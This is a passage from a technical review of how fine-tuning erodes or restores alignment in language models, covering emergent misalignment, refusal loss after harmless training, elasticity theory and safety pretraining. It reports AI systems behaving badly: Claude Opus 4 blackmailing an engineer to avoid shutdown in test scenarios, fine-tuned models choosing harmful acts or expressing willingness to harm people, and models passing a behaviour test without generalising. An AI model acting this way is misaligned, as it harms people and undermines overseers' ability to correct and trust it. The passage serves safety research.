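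Longer training explains most of this. Over eight epochs at the higher learning rate, the IFEval score dropped to 35.6 at step 20, then rose to 45.4 at step 40 and 68.4 at the end, above where it began. One epoch is 80 steps. At a fifth of the learning rate, 80 steps move the model about as far as 16 steps at the higher rate, which leaves it near the low point at step 20. Two epochs at the lower rate gave an IFEval score of 41.6 and 88.9% on a maths benchmark, nearly the same as the higher-rate run at step 40, which scored 45.4 and 88.1%. So at equal progress in maths, the lower rate made little difference to instruction following.

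The dip seems to have occurred because the model picked up the length of the example solutions before it learned to finish its reasoning. At step 20, its answers to IFEval prompts averaged 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, compared with 3,700 before training. By the last step, they averaged 3,800.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Where the loss appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
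| Joshi and colleagues | Already follows instructions | Two epochs, mostly small batches for the best settings | Mainly free-form answers, at high learning rates |
| Tang and colleagues, nutrition models | Already follows instructions | Ten epochs on a single kind of prompt | Prompts unlike the training data |
| Ren and colleagues | Base model | One to eight epochs of long reasoning | Early in training, before answers became shorter |

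The studies therefore disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. A lower learning rate helps if the model still takes enough steps to learn the task, but can leave it in a worse state if training stops halfway. Training for longer is also risky. Ren and colleagues saw broad declines when they trained for 16 epochs at a high constant rate. Over eight epochs, the IFEval score of Granite-4.1-8B, another base model, fell from 55.2 to 42.3, although its maths improved greatly. Even where general scores recovered, the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

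### Keeping the ability and losing the behaviour

Thinking Machines used further training to restore an old skill without losing the new knowledge. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026), de la Fuente and Conmy found that the same approach can remove what the first round of training added. To reduce self-interested misbehaviour, they trained Qwen3-32B on answers written by Claude, Anthropic's model, that apply a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of question. They measured how often the model chose harmful acts, including murder, in simulated scenarios, and tested its general ability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

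Training Qwen3-32B on Claude's answers made it behave better in the scenarios but lowered its score on GPQA, a science benchmark. When the researchers mixed in ordinary instructions with Qwen's own answers, the model kept most of its science ability and still behaved well. Mixing in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not restore the GPQA score. This matches Thinking Machines' experience with chat data, and suggests that the benefit comes from the model's own style of answering rather than from extra practice on general questions.

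Timing made a large difference. When the researchers added Qwen's own answers only after the training on Claude's, the GPQA score recovered but the good behaviour weakened. Thinking Machines' assistant lost no company knowledge in a similar repair, possibly because ordinary chat answers rarely involve facts about the company, so imitating the old model does not contradict them. A general outlook affects many ordinary answers, so imitating the old model there conflicts with the new behaviour.

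De la Fuente and Conmy found that later supervised fine-tuning on harmless data can erase the trained behaviour while leaving capability intact, so a developer who checked only the science score would miss the loss. The behaviour survived better if the first round of training had included the model's own answers, or if the model had first trained on documents describing the intended outlook.

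## Aligned behaviour that weakens after harmless or narrow fine-tuning

Alignment training usually comes after pretraining and teaches a model to use its existing abilities as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a crime. De la Fuente and Conmy saw later training on harmless data erase a trained outlook while general ability survived, and refusals can weaken in the same way. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models and had a judge model score their answers to 520 harmful requests, from 1 (harmless) to 5. (Max Springer, the lead author, is not the Springer of the OLMo-1B experiments.) Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.24 before fine-tuning and 3.42 after fine-tuning on a small set of school maths problems, not far below the 3.98 it scored when fine-tuned on openly harmful examples instead.

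The damage varies widely. After fine-tuning on the same maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score rose only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA it was 1.10. Two results in the paper's table, both for this model with LoRA, contradict its statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The training data did contain something bad, but it was far narrower than the resulting behaviour.

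### The wrapper account

An early explanation was that fine-tuning leaves older abilities in place and adds a thin layer on top. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, called this layer a wrapper. They studied small transformers trained on artificial strings of letters so that they would know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning.

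During pretraining, the model learned, among other things, to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version of the experiment, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the letter b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model could therefore answer correctly by counting a as before and adding one. It apparently learned this shortcut, because it did well on new strings that followed the pattern and badly on strings that did not. It also stopped giving correct answers about a.

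The model still had the old skill after fine-tuning. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to reduce errors on the old task, the model could count a's again but got worse at counting b's. A linear probe, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations, could also still recover the number of a's. Both results were clearest when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate.

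Retraining gave weaker evidence. If pretraining had included plenty of questions about b, the fine-tuned model relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps. The version with the shortcut needed about 3,000, only a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had been pretrained to count b. The deletions are more convincing because removing a handful of neurons can hardly teach a model to count.

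Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test with models that write simple children's stories. They pretrained the models to include features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to leave twists out, and then trained them to put twists back. After 30 steps of retraining, between 44% and 88% of stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a model pretrained without twists. Almost every percentage in their table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories. Some of the fine-tuned models had never fully stopped writing twists, and one still included a twist in 69% of its stories before retraining began.

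If refusal is a wrapper around an ability to give harmful answers, removing the wrapper exposes the ability. Jain and colleagues warned that a developer might do this by accident while training on an unrelated task, but their experiments do not show this happening. They removed the wrapper by training on the old task again, or by deleting neurons chosen to restore the old ability. The wrapper account does not yet explain why training on maths problems would disturb the few components that produce refusals.

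### How an update can bend towards safety

It is harder to explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety if safety depends on only a few directions in the space of weights. Max Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left it intact. If a model has three billion weights and its safety is sensitive to movement in 3,000 directions, on average only one millionth of the squared length of a random weight change would lie in those directions. Fine-tuning on maths should then almost always miss them.

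Max Springer and colleagues answer that an update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still turn towards them. They first measure the loss of a safe behaviour by how far the model's answers drift from the aligned model's, using KL divergence. For a small change Δ in the weights, this is about

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. It is the curvature formula again, applied to safe answers instead of pretraining text.

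Next comes the path that fine-tuning takes. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the Hessian of that same loss, the change in the weights after training for a time t is about

Δ ≈ −t × g + ½t² × Hg.

The first term describes movement in a straight line away from the starting point, and the second describes how the path bends because the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one.

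Two weights are enough to see this. Let x be a weight that matters for maths and y one that matters for safety, both starting at zero. Say the fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, so that increasing x helps, and increasing y helps only once x is above zero. At the start the slope with respect to y is exactly zero and training moves only x. As x grows, a slope of −cx appears in y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ½ct². If the safety loss is ½λy², it has reached

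λc²t⁴ / 8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. If the first update had already pointed partly along y, the drift would have grown in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by four. Loss that grows with the fourth power of time is tiny at first and then rises steeply, which is how Max Springer and colleagues explain safety failures that seem sudden.

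The general result is a lower limit on the damage, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The aligned model starts out giving exactly the ideal distribution of answers for each safe behaviour. The researchers say that weaker conditions would do.
- A small number of directions, all with substantial curvature, account for nearly all of the behaviour's sensitivity.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is nearly at right angles to those directions.
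- The bend Hg has a component of at least a certain size in them.
- Training follows the gradient smoothly in infinitely small steps, and the result covers only its early part.

The result depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Max Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment structurally inevitable, but that is true only for models and tasks where the path bends this way, and they did not measure the bend because it would take too much computation. Their formula for the safety loss also has an error term that can grow with the cube of the distance moved, and at short times a cube is larger than a fourth power. The law therefore holds only where that error is negligible, which the two theorems behind it do not guarantee.

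Their experiments support other parts of the theory. The estimated Fisher matrix for safe answers has a few dominant directions. They also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight changes in the fine-tuned models. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the score mostly separated datasets that did serious damage from those that did less. It failed to flag one set of ordinary instructions that badly damaged Llama, and it did not work for LoRA. They did not plot safety loss against training time to see whether it rises with the fourth power of time. Evaluating a series of early checkpoints would test this with fairly little compute.

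One kind of defence removes the part of each update that lies along a fixed set of sensitive directions. If the theory is right, those directions shift as the weights change, so the defence would have to keep recalculating them to stay effective.

### Are any directions reserved for safety?

A defence of that kind also assumes that a developer can block the sensitive directions without blocking useful learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. To find a candidate safety subspace, they subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions in which the two differed most. They built a second candidate in the same way from models trained only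 on safe answers.

They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace. Compared with random subspaces of equal size, the candidate made the maths update more useful and the harmful update more harmful. So these directions strongly affect behaviour, but their effect isn't specific to safety.

In a more realistic test, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was maths. Applying less of the update reduced usefulness and harmfulness together. If harm had its own directions, removing them should have left the maths intact. The full update raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on the five-point scale. An intermediate setting, which applied only part of the update, produced a third of the maths gain and about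 40% of the rise in harmfulness.

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace by comparing the main directions of different weight updates. Alignment training strengthens safety and harmful fine-tuning weakens it, so if both acted through a shared mechanism, their directions should overlap. In the aligned models, however, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. This may partly be because both came from short training runs that started from the same aligned model. But in the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one, which the shared starting point does not explain. In the activations, too, two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently resemble each other more than they resembled maths prompts.

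This is entanglement in Kumar and colleagues' sense, although here the evidence comes from whole subspaces, not single weights. Safety could still be sensitive to only a few directions, because maths may be sensitive to the same ones. But if useful learning uses those directions, a maths update will have a component in them from the first step, and the damage will grow with the square of training time, contrary to the fourth-power law. Ponkshe and colleagues found that both maths and harmful updates put about as much of their length into the candidate subspace as into a random one of the same size. That is closer to what Max Springer and colleagues assume, but the two groups defined their subspaces differently. Ponkshe's group used how far alignment training moved the weights, and Springer's used how strongly safe answers change when the weights move. Measuring how much of the first maths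 gradient lies in the Fisher directions would show which kind of growth to expect.

### Spillover from a local edit

Direct overlap can cause damage without a curved path. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much fine-tuning a model on a few examples must change its answers to other inputs. They call this change spillover.

Take a model that predicts a number from two features by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. A developer wants to raise its prediction by 2 for one example whose features are (1, 1). Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of that example's features and stops when both weights have risen by 1. No smaller change would achieve the edit. Now consider three inputs the developer never mentioned:

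| Features | Change in prediction |
| --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 10 |

The first input is safe because it does not respond to movement in the direction of the edit. The third changes the most even though it lies farthest from the training example, so distance does not protect an input. An edit affects other inputs to the extent that they respond to the directions it needs.

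The theorem extends this to networks in general, provided that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Let r be the size of the required edit, σ the strongest response of the fine-tuning examples to a change in the weights, and γ the weakest response of the other inputs to any direction the fine-tuning examples can push. The average squared change on the other inputs is then at least some constant times

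(γr / σ)².

An edit of size r must move the weights by at least about r/σ, and each unit of movement changes the other answers by at least γ. Keeping the weights close to where they started therefore does not help preserve those answers. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the distance the weights moved poorly predicted forgetting.

In experiments with synthetic data, spillover rose with the overlap between the two groups of inputs. Penalizing weight changes made them smaller, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large. The models were tiny, though, and Awasthi and colleagues say that language models need a more detailed study. The limit gets weaker with more fine-tuning examples, because γ is the weakest response over a growing set of directions. Spillover measures any change in the answers, for better or worse, so the theorem can explain why a narrow edit changes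 answers to unrelated questions but not why those answers become malicious.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

In all of these theories, the damage depends on how far training goes, so stopping sooner should limit it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried this on emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where "overtrained" refers to too much fine-tuning, not too much pretraining.

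They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. Each model completed 240 sentence openings, such as one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust, and a judge model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can erode alignment somewhat, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two as emergent misalignment.

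GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one. Larger models tended to be affected more (a correlation of 0.67), but this result depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout the 40 steps of training. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one.

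| Model | Last safe step, of 40 | Share of the task learned by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, the gap between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. A fourth-power law would produce a curve of this general shape, but so would many other processes with a delayed start.

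GPT-4o's developer does not release checkpoints to people who fine-tune the model, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

"Safe" here means only that a statistical test found no significant difference from a copy of the model trained on secure code. In one run, the finished Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 points worse than its secure copy but counted as aligned because the p-value was 0.051, while a Qwen3-235B model that was 1.02 points worse counted as misaligned. Some checkpoints labelled safe may therefore have been slightly misaligned already. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its secure copy, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained model, so stopping early seems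 to have hidden its misalignment without preventing it.

### When the task and the harm are close

Early stopping worked much less well when the training data were closer to the test. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the sentence completions. On average, this happened when they had learned only 38.6% of the task, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Bad medical advice teaches disregard for people's safety, which is one of the things the completions test, so part of this "misalignment" is the task itself. Early stopping worked better on a benchmark of common misconceptions, which is further from the medical data. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful on it, and in four of the six cases analysed, a checkpoint avoided this while keeping at least 90% of the task.

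*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule, rather than stopping training early, could produce a model that learned risky financial advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. For every pair of runs, they checked whether the one with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and by how much. The largest alignment advantage for a lower-loss run was small and kept shrinking as they tested more answers, as it would if it were mostly chance. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell.

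This seems to conflict with the finding that misalignment comes after the task is learned, but the two studies measured learning differently. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much of the skill of writing insecure code a model had acquired. This can reach 100% while the loss is still falling, because the model keeps becoming more confident in the exact wording of its training examples. Training on financial advice may also behave more like training on medical advice than training on code. Training loss alone would then be a poor guide to when to stop, and a developer would need to test both the task and the model's broader behaviour at each checkpoint.

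Zhang and colleagues varied only the schedule, for one model and one dataset, so better solutions could still exist. In fact Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found some by changing what training rewards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a misaligned version of it. They kept the few features that passed two tests: strengthening them made the original model misbehave, and weakening them repaired the misaligned one. During fine-tuning they then minimised

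task loss + λ × (growth of these features beyond their original level)².

The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction. It cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, most of them bad advice. Performance on the task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common. So a model can learn to give bad advice in a narrow area without becoming broadly misaligned, although ordinary training tends not to produce this result.

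When training went on for much longer, the misalignment came back despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers. This is to be expected if safety is as entangled with general learning as Ponkshe and colleagues think, because blocking a few features would leave many others available.

### Alignment that covers only its own test

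Alignment training can also fail to reach some situations in the first place, even if no later training weakens it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of cases in some versions of the test. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

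A perfect score on a test of behaviour may show only that a model has learned the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results on separate audits of their behaviour. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good examples alone reduced blackmail on the test only from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the answers in those examples reduced it to 3%.

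Training worked better when the examples put a user, not the AI, in the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the model gave advice. This reduced misbehaviour on the original test to about zero, although the training never placed the model in the dilemma. According to Clauday, three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens modelled on the test. Documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

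One plausible reason is that training examples close to the test let a model learn a response to a recognisable scenario, much as Jain and colleagues' model learned to count one letter and add one. That shortcut doesn't work for advice on many different dilemmas, so the model has to rely on something more general. The comparison with Jain and colleagues' model is only suggestive, because nobody has looked for a wrapper inside these Claude models.

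## The spring analogy: do models return to their pretraining?

Developers align a model with far less text than they use to pretrain it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (ACL 2025) that this imbalance explains why later training undoes alignment so easily. They compare a model to a spring that alignment stretches and further fine-tuning releases, and call its tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity. In the wrapper account, old abilities survive under new behaviour; elasticity adds a pull back towards the old behaviour.

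### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding encodes each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is the usual training loss measured in bits, so training also shortens the compressed text. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, and a lower rate means the model fits the dataset better.

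Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor for everything it has trained on. They arrange all possible texts in a tree that branches at each token, and assume that a model of limited size learns the tree only down to a certain depth. Its probability for each branch is the average of the probabilities in its training datasets, weighted by their sizes. To compare datasets, they define

normalized compression rate = log M − compression rate,

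where M is the number of endpoints in the dataset's shortened tree. A model that considered every endpoint equally likely would need about log M, so the difference measures how much the model gains over guessing evenly.

### Two springs in a row

The theorem concerns three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a much smaller one for alignment, and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of the pretraining set divided by that of the alignment set, and l the size of the new set divided by that of the alignment set. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalized rates for pretraining and alignment data, then

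dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, new data change the model's fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size.

Two springs joined end to end follow the same rule. The same force acts on both, and each stretches by the force divided by its stiffness, so the softer spring stretches more. Ji and colleagues let dataset size stand for stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and the dataset for the stretch:

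force ∝ size of dataset × change in KL divergence.

Suppose the pretraining set is 1,000 times the size of the alignment set. If fine-tuning moves the model away from the pretraining data by 0.001, it moves the model away from the alignment data by about 1. The theorem does not specify a constant, so the factor of 1,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Both springs stretch, meaning the model moves away from both datasets. It keeps its fit to pretraining text much better than its fit to alignment data, but that is not the same as returning to its pretrained behaviour.

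### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | Does real training meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Every token is a 0 or a 1 | Harmless, since computers store all text as bits |
| The three datasets are unrelated | No. Pretraining text also contains maths, advice and refusals |
| Probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto (heavy-tailed) distribution | Unknown. Ji and colleagues call this the theory's main limitation |
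| The model fits all the data at once | No. Developers train in stages |
| The alignment set is tiny next to pretraining, and the new set is tiny next to the alignment set | Usually true of the first, often false of the second |

The most serious departure from the theorem is that real models are trained in stages. Suppose 1% of pretraining examples and all alignment examples show a refusal, and there are 1,000 pretraining examples for every alignment example (k = 1,000). A model that fitted all the data at once would refuse (1,000 × 0.01 + 1) / 1,001, or about 1.1%, of the time. Real aligned models refuse most harmful requests, largely because they trained on the alignment data last. The theorem therefore describes a model on which alignment barely worked.

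Another problem is that Ji and colleagues interpret a higher normalized rate as worse compression, when by the formula it means better compression. In their proof, both rates rise, so taken literally, the new data improve the fit to both older datasets. For the alignment data, this does follow from the assumptions, because unrelated new data add a little probability to texts that pretraining made very unlikely, and some of those texts are in the alignment set. For the pretraining data, the proof omits a term at least as large as the one it keeps, and the fit gets worse when that term is restored. So the theorem does not show that new data damage alignment, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

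### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues call a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour "resistance". To test for it, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on ordinary instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then compared how easily an earlier checkpoint could be trained on a later one's answers (forwards) and the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers (backwards). The training loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

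This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining. The two directions use different texts, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict. The later checkpoint was also trained from the earlier one, so it could have been relearning something recent.

The rebound experiment is more informative. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models still wrote positive text. They repeated the experiment with safe and then unsafe answers to questions. Models trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. All the scores dropped steeply after a small amount of opposing data and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep drop to rebound while the model is far from its pretrained behaviour, and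 the levelling off to resistance once it is close.

The initial drop was steeper, and the later decline slower, in the larger of three Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken between 2 and 3 trillion training tokens. Ji and colleagues also saw the effect in a model with 72 billion parameters and when they reversed the order, training on negative reviews first. They saw it again when they replaced the second round with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

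These trends have other possible causes. Going from 2 to 3 trillion tokens makes the pretraining spring only 1.5 times as stiff, and the greater sensitivity that Springer and colleagues blame for catastrophic overtraining could also make later checkpoints drop faster. The ratio k does not include the number of parameters, and larger models may just learn the negative reviews more quickly.

### Back to pretraining, or towards the new data?

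In the rebound experiment, the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so almost any theory predicts a fall. Most theories also predict that the fall slows down, because each step of SFT depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the training examples, which shrinks as the model learns. It is harder to explain why the models that started higher ended lower. Elasticity could explain this, but a longer first round may also have taught the models more about film reviews in general, which helped them learn the negative ones.

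A better test uses new data that neither favour nor oppose the aligned behaviour. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.1. After DPO on safety data, the model complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. Compliance rose to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions and was 67.9% after 5,000. The instructions contained no harmful requests. If the plateau is near the model's compliance rate before alignment, this fast loss and plateau fit the spring analogy better than they fit a pull towards the new data.

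Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, directly measured whether harmless fine-tuning brings a model closer to its pretrained version. They selected 3,000 of 15,000 ordinary instructions in three ways: at random, by largest gradients, or by medium-sized gradients.

| Model and training examples | KL from pretrained model | KL from aligned model |
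| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and damaged safety the most. Qwen complied with 18.4% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% after training on examples with middling gradients. But even in the worst case, LLaMA stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one. All three selections contained the same number of examples, so the spring law doesn't predict a difference between them. Bach and colleagues found that the large-gradient examples were often questions with very short answers, unlike an assistant's wordy style,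 so part of the apparent return to pretraining could be a change of format.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. Among the weights that alignment had changed most, the large gradients pointed back slightly more than the medium-sized ones did, but only in the last layer. They treat this result as preliminary.

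### A theory without dataset sizes

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound by analysing single training steps. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Each step of SFT raises the score of the token in the training example and lowers every token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the reduction is largest for the tokens the model already favours.

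Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token and tokens do not affect each other, one step changes a in proportion to

a(1 − a) × (rebound + drive), with rebound = (1 − a) × N₋ − a × N₊.

The drive is positive if the new data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers, and negative if they resemble the other answers more. N₊ measures how narrow the aligned answers are, and N₋ does the same for the others. Each is the sum of the squares of the answers' shares of their group. If the aligned answers consist of one stock refusal, N₊ is 1, and if they consist of ten equally likely refusals, it is 0.1.

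Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among ten harmful answers. If it has a single stock refusal, the rebound is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the rebound is −0.08, so the rebound with the stock refusal is about 11 times as strong. In either case, the model becomes less safe unless the new data favour refusal enough to offset the rebound.

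This formula has no term for pretraining. If refusals and other answers are equally varied, the rebound disappears when the model refuses half the time, whatever the base model did. The formula also applies in both directions, so a badly behaved model should be unstable too. The full theory covers longer answers and adds a term for how much training on one text changes predictions on another.

Huang and colleagues gave base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families a short round of ordinary instruction training, then tested these predictions on them. Models they had made safe lost that safety quickly when trained on unsafe answers, and models they had trained on bad advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice. They then taught models to refuse the same harmful requests with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, natural answers or answers in ten different styles.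 Safety started at the same level but declined faster when the refusals were narrower, even if the second round of training contained only ordinary instructions, a difference that dataset size alone does not predict.

They also tested whether a model is the same as the original once its behaviour has returned to its starting level. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety score returned to its original value. In one run, the resulting models still gave the safe answers a higher probability than the original model had. The original's average log-probability per token was −1.376, a typical probability of about 25%. The average was −1.152 for the model given 128 steps of safe training, and −1.041, or about 35%, for the one given 1,024 steps, the longest used. Models with more safe training also relearned the safe behaviour faster.

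The behaviour therefore returned without the model going back to its pretrained state. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment similarly persisted in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of standard questions, but a prompt that resembled the coding data brought back substantial misalignment on two of eight questions.

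Huang and colleagues say that a pull towards pretraining may still exist alongside these traces, so their theory refines the spring account more than it replaces it. The theory covers only SFT on limited data and assumes that the way texts influence each other stays fairly stable. The experiments test its qualitative predictions but don't measure either force.

### Putting the wanted behaviour into pretraining

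If models do return to their pretraining, developers could put the behaviour they want into the pretraining data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining*. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and added refusals and moral lessons. After the usual safety training, both these models and standard ones complied with almost no harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on harmless school maths, the standard model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model pretrained on all three kinds of added text complied with 20.0%.

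This fits the spring analogy, but another result from the same experiments does not. A model pretrained only on the safest web pages complied with 43.8%, more than the standard model. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little harmful text to learn how to respond to it.

More safety text does not reliably make a model safer after fine-tuning either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced safety text at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. With ordinary sampling, models were safest after maths fine-tuning when the safety text began at around 20%, even though starting earlier would have given them more of it.

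Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of elasticity in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Adding stories, articles and papers about well-behaved AI systems, as about 1% of the text, lowered the base model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 9% in scenarios with one good and one bad option. On questions they had written no matching documents for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Both models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model.

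Pretraining had a lasting effect, but order again mattered as well as quantity. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in a final billion tokens, they used less than a tenth as many documents, and the rate after later training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout.

They then fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Pretraining had used about 140 times as much text as SFT, and the new data was less than a fifth the size of the SFT data, so the theorem's size conditions roughly held. The spring analogy predicts that each model will drift back to its own pretrained level. A smaller, earlier version of the test had seemed to show this, but in the larger one the models generally stayed at the levels they had reached after SFT and DPO.

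## Steering vectors that fail on new prompts

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a steered model has no earlier weights to drift back towards. When steering fails, it is usually because the vector never worked for that kind of input. The vector is computed from a limited set of examples, and the same vector is then added to the model's activations on every prompt.

### An average of many differences

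Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and others introduced in 2023, is a popular steering method. It starts from questions with two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the target behaviour, such as flattering the user.

1. Run the model on each question with each answer letter attached, and record the activations at that letter in one chosen layer.
2. Average the activations for the answers that show the behaviour, average those for the answers that do not, and subtract the second average from the first.
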